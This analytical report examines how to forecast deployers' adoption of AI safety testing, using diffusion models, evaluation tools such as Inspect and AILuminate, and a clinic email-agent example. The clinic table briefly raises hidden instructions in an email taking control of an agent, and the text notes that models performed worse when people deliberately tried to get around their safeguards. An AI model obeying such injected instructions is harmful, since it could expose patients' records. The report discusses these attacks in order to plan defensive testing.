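Developers have published internal safety results for five agents, so a forecaster can tell only that the share of agents tested internally is between 17% and 100%. Publication dates record when companies began to disclose results, which may be years after they began testing. If a law required every vendor to publish its results next year, a forecaster could mistake years of earlier testing for a sudden rise in adoption.

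Secrecy also limits imitation, since a firm can't copy tests it doesn't know about. If most testing stays private, imitation could remain weak even when a large share of firms has in fact adopted it.

### How Inspect spread among evaluators

Inspect is free software for building and running tests of AI models. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), released it in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* described it as the first such platform released for wider use by a state-backed body. In November 2024, AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact added Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests.

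The library grew from dozens of tests at its launch to more than 90 by September 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 200, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The table lists the organizations named as users in these records.

| Organization | Role | Known use of Inspect or its library | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government evaluator | Runs many of its own tests on Inspect | From May 2024 |
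| Apollo Research | Independent evaluator | Builds all new tests on Inspect | November 2024 |
| METR | Independent evaluator | Has moved from its own tool, Vivaria | By June 2026 |
| CAISI | US government evaluator | Based its version of a hacking test on the library's copy | By September 2025 |
| RAND | Research organization | Named as a user | By September 2025 |

All five study or test AI models, mostly ones made by other organizations, and none is a deployer in the sense that a hospital or a bank is. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* mentions that frontier AI companies had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, but doesn't name them or describe how they use it.

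Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) gives unusually detailed reasons for the company's switch. After a three-month trial, Apollo decided to retire its own software. It expected to spend weeks moving its existing tests and to have less control over design, but it could share tests more easily with partners and avoid building features that others needed too. It also expected these benefits to grow as more organizations adopted Inspect.

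Evaluators have a concrete reason to imitate each other, because they can exchange tests and each new user makes the software more useful to the rest. That reason applies much less to a hospital that wants to check one assistant for its own nurses and has no tests to exchange. An estimate of q based on evaluators would therefore probably be too high for deployers.

Inspect began in a government agency and spread to specialist evaluators, with help from open-source contributors. A forecaster who watched only the commercial hubs on the supply-chain map would have missed that agency, the most important organization in this case.

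Forecasters can also go wrong by counting contributors' employers as adopters. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal from September 2025, lists a contributor who was also a senior software engineer at CommBank, an Australian bank, but this is not evidence that the bank tests its AI systems with Inspect.

The proposal also describes problems that might make deployers hesitate. Staff at AISI and CAISI reported tests that crashed or failed without anyone noticing, and users had to make their own quality checks. The maintainers asked for funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. If government specialists find the tests hard to trust, a small insurer with no AI engineers is unlikely to run them regularly without outside help.

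### AILuminate and the companies it grades

AILuminate began with closer ties to large companies. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, released it on December 4, 2024. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* reports that the working group behind it included technical experts from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, as well as academics and civil society representatives. A French version followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

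The benchmark sends prompts about hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations to a chat system. Other AI models then check whether the system's answers break the benchmark's rules. A system is graded "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many violating answers as a reference system. Vendors don't see the prompts in advance, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass.

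AIwire's *MLCommons Launches AILuminate Benchmark to Measure Safety of LLMs* (2024) presents the benchmark's grades as something companies can use immediately in their decisions. But the grades don't show who has adopted the benchmark. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons ran version 1.0 itself on publicly available systems, so a vendor can receive a grade without running the test.

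Helping to design a benchmark isn't adoption either. In a later French-language report, MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that it left out because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. NVIDIA's experts had nevertheless helped to develop AILuminate.

A deployer could check a vendor's AILuminate grade before buying, or run the benchmark on its own system. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that the benchmark works on a model alone or on a complete system with filters and other safeguards. Checking a grade or running the benchmark need not leave a public record, so a forecaster would need to ask deployers directly.

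Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several frontier models as "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse when users deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. A deployer whose system is open to the public would also need to test it against such attacks.

Inspect and AILuminate are also among the better-known suites, so they make adoption look more likely than it is for a typical suite. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a review of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers and researchers had used only twelve of them to evaluate leading models. A forecaster who assumes that a new suite will eventually reach most deployers is ignoring the many suites that hardly anyone used.

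### Downloads, single tests and routine use

Download counts are the easiest figures to obtain and probably the least useful. The *inspect-ai* page on pepy.tech shows 115.5 million downloads of Inspect in total and 3.7 million over 30 days. These figures include downloads by automated systems that reinstall software each time a programmer changes some code. About 1,200 such systems, each installing Inspect 100 times a day, would account for the entire 30-day figure.

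The count can also be too low, because a company may download the software once, keep a copy and install it on hundreds of machines. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts "highly inaccurate" and gives stored copies as one reason.

The download counts also change too fast to reflect the number of users. The breakdown by version on pepy.tech implies about 24 million downloads over a quarter, or an average of 8 million a month, which is more than twice the latest monthly figure. Half of Inspect's users are unlikely to have left within weeks, so a change in a few automated systems is a more plausible explanation.

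A single test is better evidence, because someone had to choose a system, run the test and look at the result. But the result may apply only to the version tested. Routine use means an organization runs tests whenever it changes the system. Apollo's commitment to build all its new tests on Inspect comes close to this, and it is the only switch to Inspect in the table with an exact date. METR's *Vivaria* page announces METR's move but gives no start date.

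### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Deployers can also adopt a general method for managing AI risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, is an international standard for managing AI, and firms can be certified to it.

The AI Agent Index gives only an indirect measure of their use. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents claim to meet at least one standard, but the standards counted include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern information security, as well as ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic claims ISO/IEC 42001 for Claude Code, but Staufer and colleagues don't report how many others do. Their full data are public, so a forecaster could count the claims, but the count would cover only 30 prominent products and would be little guide to the hospitals and insurers that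 buy them.

A survey of deployers would be more useful if it asked precise questions. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were "at least experimenting" with AI agents. That wording covers a trial by one employee as well as a system that thousands use every day. A question about whether a firm "uses" the NIST framework would be just as broad, since a firm could answer yes because it held a training session, wrote a policy document or changed how it runs its AI.

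In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined how a firm could use the NIST framework without becoming safer. They cite earlier work on a gap between awareness and adoption but do not quantify it. In their own study, an AI model played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person in charge of the AI system. In each role, the model had to apply the framework to three difficult situations, such as signs that the lender was treating a protected group differently.

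The lender used either a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants or a chatbot-style "copilot" that helps staff assess them. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which an AI model scored.

| Result | Scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the framework to the assigned role | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
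| Improved how the organization managed the system | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausibly reduced a risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The framework suited the scoring model better than the copilot because the model's scores and thresholds give managers something definite to check. Much of the copilot's risk comes from how staff rely on its suggestions. This is a problem for the many deployers that use AI this way.

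Authority also mattered. All 30 responses from senior executives improved how the organization managed the system, compared with three of the 30 from the people in charge of the system. Those people could see problems but often couldn't order a change. If real firms are similar, a partner's engineer may persuade another engineer to try the framework, but serious use will depend on an executive.

Simons and Broniatowski don't claim to predict how real managers behave, and results differed between roles partly because the study gave them different authority. The results are still a reason for caution about surveys. All 120 simulated managers could truthfully have said they used the framework, but only 22 of their responses (18%) plausibly reduced a risk.

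### What a deployer inherits and what it still has to test

HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents by filling in templates, and it runs only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can test those models, and HubSpot can test its platform, but neither can test every agent that a customer builds. Staufer and colleagues warn that relying only on documents about the model could give buyers "false assurance".

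Suppose a clinic uses a platform like Breeze to build an agent that answers patients' emails. The agent can look up appointments and records, and it runs whenever an email arrives.

| Question | Who can test it |
|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous advice when asked? | The model's developer, before release |
| Does the platform keep one customer's data apart from another's? | The platform's vendor |
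| Can hidden instructions in an email take control of the agent? | All three, but only the clinic can test its own setup |
| Does the agent open only the records it needs? | The clinic |
| Does it send the right information to the right patient? | The clinic |
| Can staff stop it in the middle of a task? | The vendor and the clinic |

The later questions depend on the tools, data and permissions the clinic has added, so the model's developer can't answer them. An agent could pass every test for dangerous advice and still send a patient's results to the wrong address. Permissions matter especially on Breeze, where actions need a person's approval by default but an agent that starts automatically can act without approval. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent while it is running.

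The vendor can't practically test every possible setup, but the clinic needs to test only the one it uses. An agent with ten tools, each of which can be off, on with approval, or on without approval, has 3^10, or 59,049, possible setups.

But even one setup can take a lot of testing. Suppose the agent sends one reply in a thousand to the wrong patient. A trial with 100 emails has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.999^100). The clinic would need about 3,000 test emails for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the clinic gets 1,000 real emails a week, the agent would make about one of these mistakes weekly.

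The clinic should also repeat the tests when the underlying model changes, because its earlier results might no longer apply. Breeze selects the model automatically, so the model could change without the clinic deciding to change it.

Existing suites cover only part of this work. The clinic could use AILuminate to check the agent's answers for harmful content, but the benchmark is for general-purpose chat systems and doesn't test whether an agent opens the wrong record. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate agent standard that is still in development. Inspect can run tests that involve tools, but someone would have to write tests that match the clinic's records and rules.

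In inheritance, a vendor's change reaches all its customers at once. When OpenAI evaluates a new model, every business that uses it through Breeze benefits on the same day, but that does not mean any of them has tested its own agent. A forecaster who counted them all as adopters would put adoption at 100% on the first day, even if no customer ever ran a test.

### The dates available for a forecast

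There appears to be no public series of dates for fitting a Bass curve to deployers' adoption of safety testing. The AI Agent Index describes agents as of a single date. An earlier edition covered 67 agents, but Staufer and colleagues changed the selection criteria and kept only nine fields unchanged, so comparing the two editions doesn't give a rate of adoption. The index records when companies released their agents, but those dates don't show when anyone first tested the agents for safety.

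The closest thing to a time series of adoption is the number of people who have contributed to Inspect. It started near zero in May 2024, passed 50 by November 2024 and passed 240 by June 2026. The number grew by about 100 a year at first and 120 a year afterwards. Strong imitation would normally speed up growth much more over two years, so the figures look more like steady outside influence. But there are only three figures, all rounded, and they are counts of programmers, most of whom may have no connection to a deployer.

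Repeating the 2025 index every year with the same fields would give a usable time series on disclosure. To measure testing, researchers would have to ask a random sample of deployers when they first and last tested their own systems. Without the date of the last test, a clinic that ran one trial two years ago would count the same as one that tests after every change.

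## Estimating a saturation date from early adopters

To estimate when 90% of deployers will test their own AI systems, a forecaster needs to know when firms in a random sample first and last tested theirs, who each firm's partners are, and whether those partners influenced it. Influence is the hardest of these to establish, because firms that work together often resemble each other and respond to the same laws and publicity.

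### Choosing the population and recording dates

The forecaster should fix the population before looking at adoption, for example as all hospitals in one country that used an AI assistant on January 1, 2027. Hospitals that start using one later belong in separate groups by starting year. The forecaster should define adoption just as exactly, for example as having run a safety test on the hospital's own system within the past twelve months.

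The records must include firms that have not adopted. Van den Bulte and Iyengar (2011) showed in *Tricked by Truncation* that leaving them out can create false evidence of social contagion, in which adopters influence others to adopt. Suppose firms never influence each other and 3% of non-adopters adopt each year. If a researcher collects only the firms that adopted within ten years, 11% of them adopt in the first year, and 51% of those yet to adopt do so in the ninth. The rate seems to rise as adopters accumulate only because the sample excludes firms that didn't adopt within ten years.

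Missing ties also cause errors. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, which models obesity as if it spread between people, describes two kinds of error. Both can be seen in the earlier formula, −ln(1 − G_k) = pt + kS. Suppose p is 0.03 and S, the accumulated pressure per tie, is 0.05 after two years. If the survey misses two ties for every firm, the intercept rises from 0.06 to 0.16, and the forecaster estimates p at 0.08. If it instead misses half of each firm's ties, the estimate of S doubles to 0.10.

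### Estimating outside influence

Dover and colleagues estimate p from the period before adoption takes off. Hardly anyone has an adopter to copy at that stage, so new adoptions per year are roughly p times the number of eventual adopters.

We can test this on an invented population of 1,000 deployers, of which 600 have one tie, 300 have five and 100 have twenty. Ties are random, p is 0.03, and each adopting partner adds 0.18 per year to a firm's rate of adoption. In the mean-field model, about eight firms adopt in the first three months, almost all because of outside influence. But a count of eight has a standard error of about three, so the estimate of p could easily be off by a third. About 52 firms adopt over the whole first year, a count with a smaller relative error, but imitation accounts for over 20 of them and raises the estimate of p to 0.052.

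Early adoptions also give only the product of p and the number of eventual adopters. Eight adoptions in three months fit 1,000 eventual adopters with a p of 0.03 about as well as 500 with a p of 0.06.

### Comparing firms with one, five and twenty ties

In the invented population, S reaches 0.05 after two years. The formula then gives adoption rates of 10% for firms with one tie, 27% for firms with five and 65% for firms with twenty.

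Now suppose that firms don't influence each other, but a law applies to the twenty-tie firms and raises their rate of adoption by 0.5 per year. Adoption after two years is again 65% among these hubs, but only 6% among firms with one or five ties. A forecaster who watched only the hubs couldn't tell the two cases apart, but a sample of five-tie firms would probably reveal the difference. In a sample of 30, the chance of finding at least five adopters is 93% if contact drives adoption and 3% if the law does.

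Firms with more ties are usually larger, which weakens the comparison. If outside influence rises steadily with size, adding 0.025 per year for each tie, all three groups match the contact case after two years. Data from a year earlier can separate the two explanations, because imitation starts slowly, when there are few adopters to copy, while steady outside influence acts from the first day.

| What drives adoption | 1 tie, year two | 5 ties, year two | 20 ties, year two | 20 ties, year one | 90% of all deployers |
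|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with adopters | 10% | 27% | 65% | 14% | 11 years |
| Law for twenty-tie firms | 6% | 6% | 65% | 41% | 73 years |
| Steady pressure that rises with size | 10% | 27% | 65% | 41% | 33 years |

Under the law, the small firms take as long to reach 90% adoption as firms with no ties, about 77 years. (The whole population gets there a little sooner because it includes the hubs.)

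Comparing firms of the same size that have different numbers of ties also helps. If a hospital with twenty partners adopts no earlier than an equally large one with five, the number of partners probably isn't why large hospitals adopt early.

### Fitting the model and projecting the tail

To project the contact case, the forecaster finds the influence per tie that makes S equal 0.05 at year two, here 0.18 per year, and runs the same equations forward. Total adoption reaches 90% after about 11 years, or about 12 under the method of Miller and colleagues, which follows each tie separately.

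Sampling error has little effect on this date. With 100 hubs, an observed adoption share of 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so S could be anywhere from 0.038 to 0.066, which puts saturation at about 12 years and 10 years respectively. The three explanations in the table give dates more than sixty years apart, so a forecast of "10 to 12 years" leaves out most of the uncertainty unless the forecaster has ruled out the other explanations.

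Forecasters should also fit the model using the share of a firm's partners that have adopted, instead of the number, in case firms respond to the share. *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks* notes that researchers usually measure exposure as a share. If the two versions fit equally well but give different dates, the forecast should include both.

Fitting a plain Bass curve to total adoption is easier, but it gives poor estimates early on. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien found that, across twelve innovations, when observed adoption increased by 10%, the estimated number of eventual adopters rose by about 5%, the estimate of q fell by about 10%, and the estimate of p rose by about 15%.

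They found similar shifts in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model can't be the only cause. A short, noisy record contains too little information to estimate three unknowns accurately. In conditions typical of marketing, the method they studied can underestimate both p and the number of eventual adopters by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. If the true values are p = 0.03, q = 0.4 and 1,000 eventual adopters, a forecaster with these errors would expect 800 adopters and put saturation at 9.8 years instead of 11.3.

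The estimated ceiling is also often close to the number of adopters so far. A Bass curve fitted in December 2025 to the twelve published safety frameworks would therefore probably have given a ceiling near twelve, regardless of what the remaining firms were planning.

This drift has no simple correction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that its direction depends on how lopsided the adoption curve is, which a forecaster doesn't yet know early on. A more flexible curve doesn't necessarily help either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the models for six innovations, the estimates shifted more.

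Data on individual adopters are more useful. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) used 33 quarters of data on home solar panels to forecast the next five. The Bass model's forecasts of new adopters were off by 47% on average, compared with 22% for a model of each household's rate of adoption and 16% for the best model of households' choices. The researchers attribute the Bass model's larger errors to adoption not yet having formed an S-curve, and AI deployers' safety testing is probably at a similarly early stage. All of these errors are for forecasts about a year ahead, however, and a saturation date may be a decade away.

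A forecaster could learn more from limited data by studying several safety practices together. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves* describes a way to analyze several innovations at once and applies it to bribery in pop radio. The method relies on the usual rule that an S-curve is a sign of imitation.

However, an S-curve is weak evidence of imitation. If a test suite gets cheaper every year and firms differ in what they are willing to pay, adoption can follow an S-curve even if no firm knows what the others are doing.

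### Evidence of influence among doctors

A study of doctors shows how a common cause can be mistaken for influence. In the 1950s, Coleman, Katz and Menzel recorded when doctors in four Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic, and whom they asked for advice. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, made the drug a standard example of a product spreading through personal contacts.

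Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalyzed 121 of the doctors over 17 months, during which 105 adopted. They measured exposure to earlier adopters in four ways. Without advertising in the model, all four measures had a statistically significant effect, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for the most exposed doctors as for those with no exposure. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, all four effects were no longer statistically significant.

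Tetracycline's history supports their explanation. The drug's first seller, Lederle, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, and its salespeople visited doctors everywhere. When asked what had first influenced them to adopt, 57% of doctors named a salesperson and 7% a colleague. Tetracycline also resembled drugs they already used, so they had little need for a colleague's opinion.

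But the advertising data have only one value per month for all doctors, so anything else that rose at the same pace as Lederle's advertising could have produced the same result. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model doesn't separate hearing about the drug from deciding to use it, which could hide a moderate effect of colleagues on the decision. They measured exposure by the share of a doctor's contacts who had adopted, so they didn't test the counting rule under which hubs adopt earlier. The dispute remains open, since an analysis of the same data with a separate baseline for each city and month finds an effect of doctors' contacts.

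Studies of newer drugs did find influence between doctors after accounting for marketing. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found that the strength of this influence depended on how much the earlier adopters used the drug. For AI safety, this is a reason to record how often a firm's partners run tests, as well as whether they have ever run one. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, still found influence after controlling for time, individual salespeople and local conditions. It estimated a social multiplier of about 11%, so contagion added only modestly to the effect of marketing.

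AI deployers also hear about safety practices from vendors' salespeople, consultants, regulators and the news. A forecaster who doesn't record these influences could repeat the mistake in the early tetracycline studies. But a new and costly testing program is less familiar to deployers than another antibiotic was to doctors, so partners' experience may matter more to deployers than colleagues' experience did to doctors.

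### Partners that resemble each other

Firms may also choose partners like themselves. If cautious firms prefer cautious partners and tend to test early, adoption will cluster among partners even if no firm copies another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that records of ties and behavior alone can't separate unmeasured similarity from influence. To separate them, researchers must either measure the traits that affect both partner choice and adoption or make strong assumptions.

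The direction of ties doesn't reliably separate influence from similarity. In earlier work on obesity, Christakis and Fowler argued that if Ann names Beth as a friend but Beth doesn't name Ann, influence should run mainly from Beth to Ann, while similarity should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who never influenced each other. In about 77% of them, the estimates still differed in the direction expected from influence.

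One remedy they suggest is to repeatedly split the population at random into two halves and check whether past behavior in one half predicts later behavior in the other. This avoids selecting people by their ties, but the test is weak, and a law that affected both halves could also make past behavior in one predict later behavior in the other.

They also suggested using clusters in the network as a substitute for the hidden traits. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that this can work. If similar members form ties more often, the pattern of ties shows who is similar, and controlling for that similarity removes the bias as the network grows. Um (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence Accounting for Latent Network Homophily*, also includes the uncertainty about each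 member's position in the estimate of influence.

The AI supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues violates this method's assumptions, even though the map's communities look suited to the method. Shalizi and McFowland assume that ties stay fixed during the study and that members' positions capture every trait that affects who has ties with whom. The AI network is growing quickly, and the map's clusters depend partly on which 36 organizations Cen and colleagues searched for.

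### Deadlines and defaults as tests of influence

A better approach is to find firms whose partners adopted for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves. Staggered deadlines can provide such cases. Suppose a state requires safety tests from large hospitals in 2027 and from large insurers in 2028, but never from their small software suppliers. If adoption spreads through contact, the hospitals' suppliers should start adopting faster in 2027 and the insurers' suppliers a year later. If growing publicity about AI accidents drives adoption, both groups should speed up at the same time. A one-year lag between the groups would show that adoption passes along business ties, but not whether suppliers were imitating their customers or meeting contract demands.

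Existing laws on safety frameworks are less helpful. The European, Californian and New York rules start at different times, but they mostly cover the same large developers, so there is no similar group with a later deadline to compare them with.

Changes in vendors' default settings could also show whether partners influence adoption. Suppose a vendor turns on safety logging for all its customers, giving 50 firms that use other vendors their first adopting partner. With the values in the invented example, nine or ten of the 50 should adopt within a year, compared with one or two if partners have no influence. The vendor's own customers don't count, since they inherited the setting. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the 50 firms may not have noticed a change that their partners hardly noticed themselves.

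Where no such event has occurred, a forecaster can at least check whether adoption is linked between firms even where influence was impossible. *Spatiotemporal network structure among “friends of friends” reveals contagious disease process* did this for an infection among birds, testing whether a bird's infection was linked to infections in birds that could not have passed it on, given the timing of their contacts. For AI, the forecaster could check whether firms that adopted in 2027 were unusually likely to sign their next deals with other early adopters. A partner that a firm first met in 2028 can't have influenced it in 2027, so a strong link would point to similarity between the firms rather than influence.

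An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. An industry body could pay for safety tests at randomly chosen deployers, then compare their partners with the partners of deployers it didn't choose.

### Firms that never adopt, revised practices and quitting

Forecasters can't tell from early data how many firms will eventually adopt. Suppose only outside influence matters. If every firm will eventually adopt and p is 0.03, adoption reaches 5.8% after two years. If only 60% ever will and their p is 0.05, it reaches 5.7%. The gap is still less than one percentage point after five years, but in the second case adoption never reaches 90%.

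*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) shows that a forecaster needs to see at least about N^(2/3) adoptions to learn the final number of adopters, N. If N is 1,000, that is 100 adoptions. When imitation drives nearly all adoption, that point comes no earlier than two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. It can come sooner when outside influence is stronger. In the plain Bass model with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the hundredth of 1,000 adoptions comes after 2.2 years and the peak after six. The N^(2/3) figure is only a minimum, for data that follow the model exactly.

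The forecaster could ask non-adopters what would make them adopt, and publish separate results for several adoption ceilings. A hospital that says it will test only if required by law shouldn't count as an eventual adopter in a forecast that assumes no new law.

Revising a standard can change its adoption rate even when no firm changes what it does. If 40% of deployers follow a testing standard and a new version adds a requirement that half of those deployers don't meet, adoption of the current version drops to 20%. The forecaster should define adoption by particular actions, such as testing after every model change, and keep that definition through later versions. A major new requirement is better treated as a separate practice with its own adoption curve.

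Quitting can prevent saturation on a network too, as in the plain Bass model. In the invented population, a firm with one tie adopts at a rate of 0.21 per year if its partner has adopted. If adopters quit at rate d and can later return, the share of such firms that follow the practice levels off at 0.21/(0.21 + d). That share stays below 90%, too low to count as saturation, if more than about 2.3% of adopters quit each year.

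To rule out such a low rate, the forecaster would have to follow about 130 one-tie adopters for a year and see none of them quit. The invented population doesn't have that many until year three, when 96% of the hubs have already adopted, so the forecaster can't rule out the rate until year four at the earliest. By then total adoption has already peaked, a little after year two.

### The minimum data for publishing a date

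The table gives approximate minimum numbers for the invented population. A practice that spreads more slowly would need more firms or a longer wait.

| Data | Minimum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One-tie firms, adopters or not, at year two | 240 | Detect adoption above the 6% due to outside influence |
| Five-tie firms at year two | 30 | Separate contact from a law aimed at hubs |
| Twenty-tie firms at years one and two | 30 | Separate imitation from steady pressure on large firms |
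| Firms whose partners adopted because of a deadline or default | 50 | Check that partners cause adoption |
| One-tie adopters followed for a year | 130, with none quitting | Rule out a quitting rate that prevents saturation |

The one-tie sample is the largest because 10% and 6% are hard to tell apart, and 240 firms give only an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One-tie firms also determine the saturation date, so a larger sample of hubs can't replace them.

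Before publishing, the forecaster should set aside the latest year of data, fit the model to the earlier years and predict the missing year separately for each group. If the prediction for firms with only one tie fails, the forecaster has no basis for a saturation date, even if the prediction for hubs is perfect. If it succeeds, the forecaster can publish a range of dates, along with the assumed ceiling, the quitting rate and any laws assumed in the forecast.
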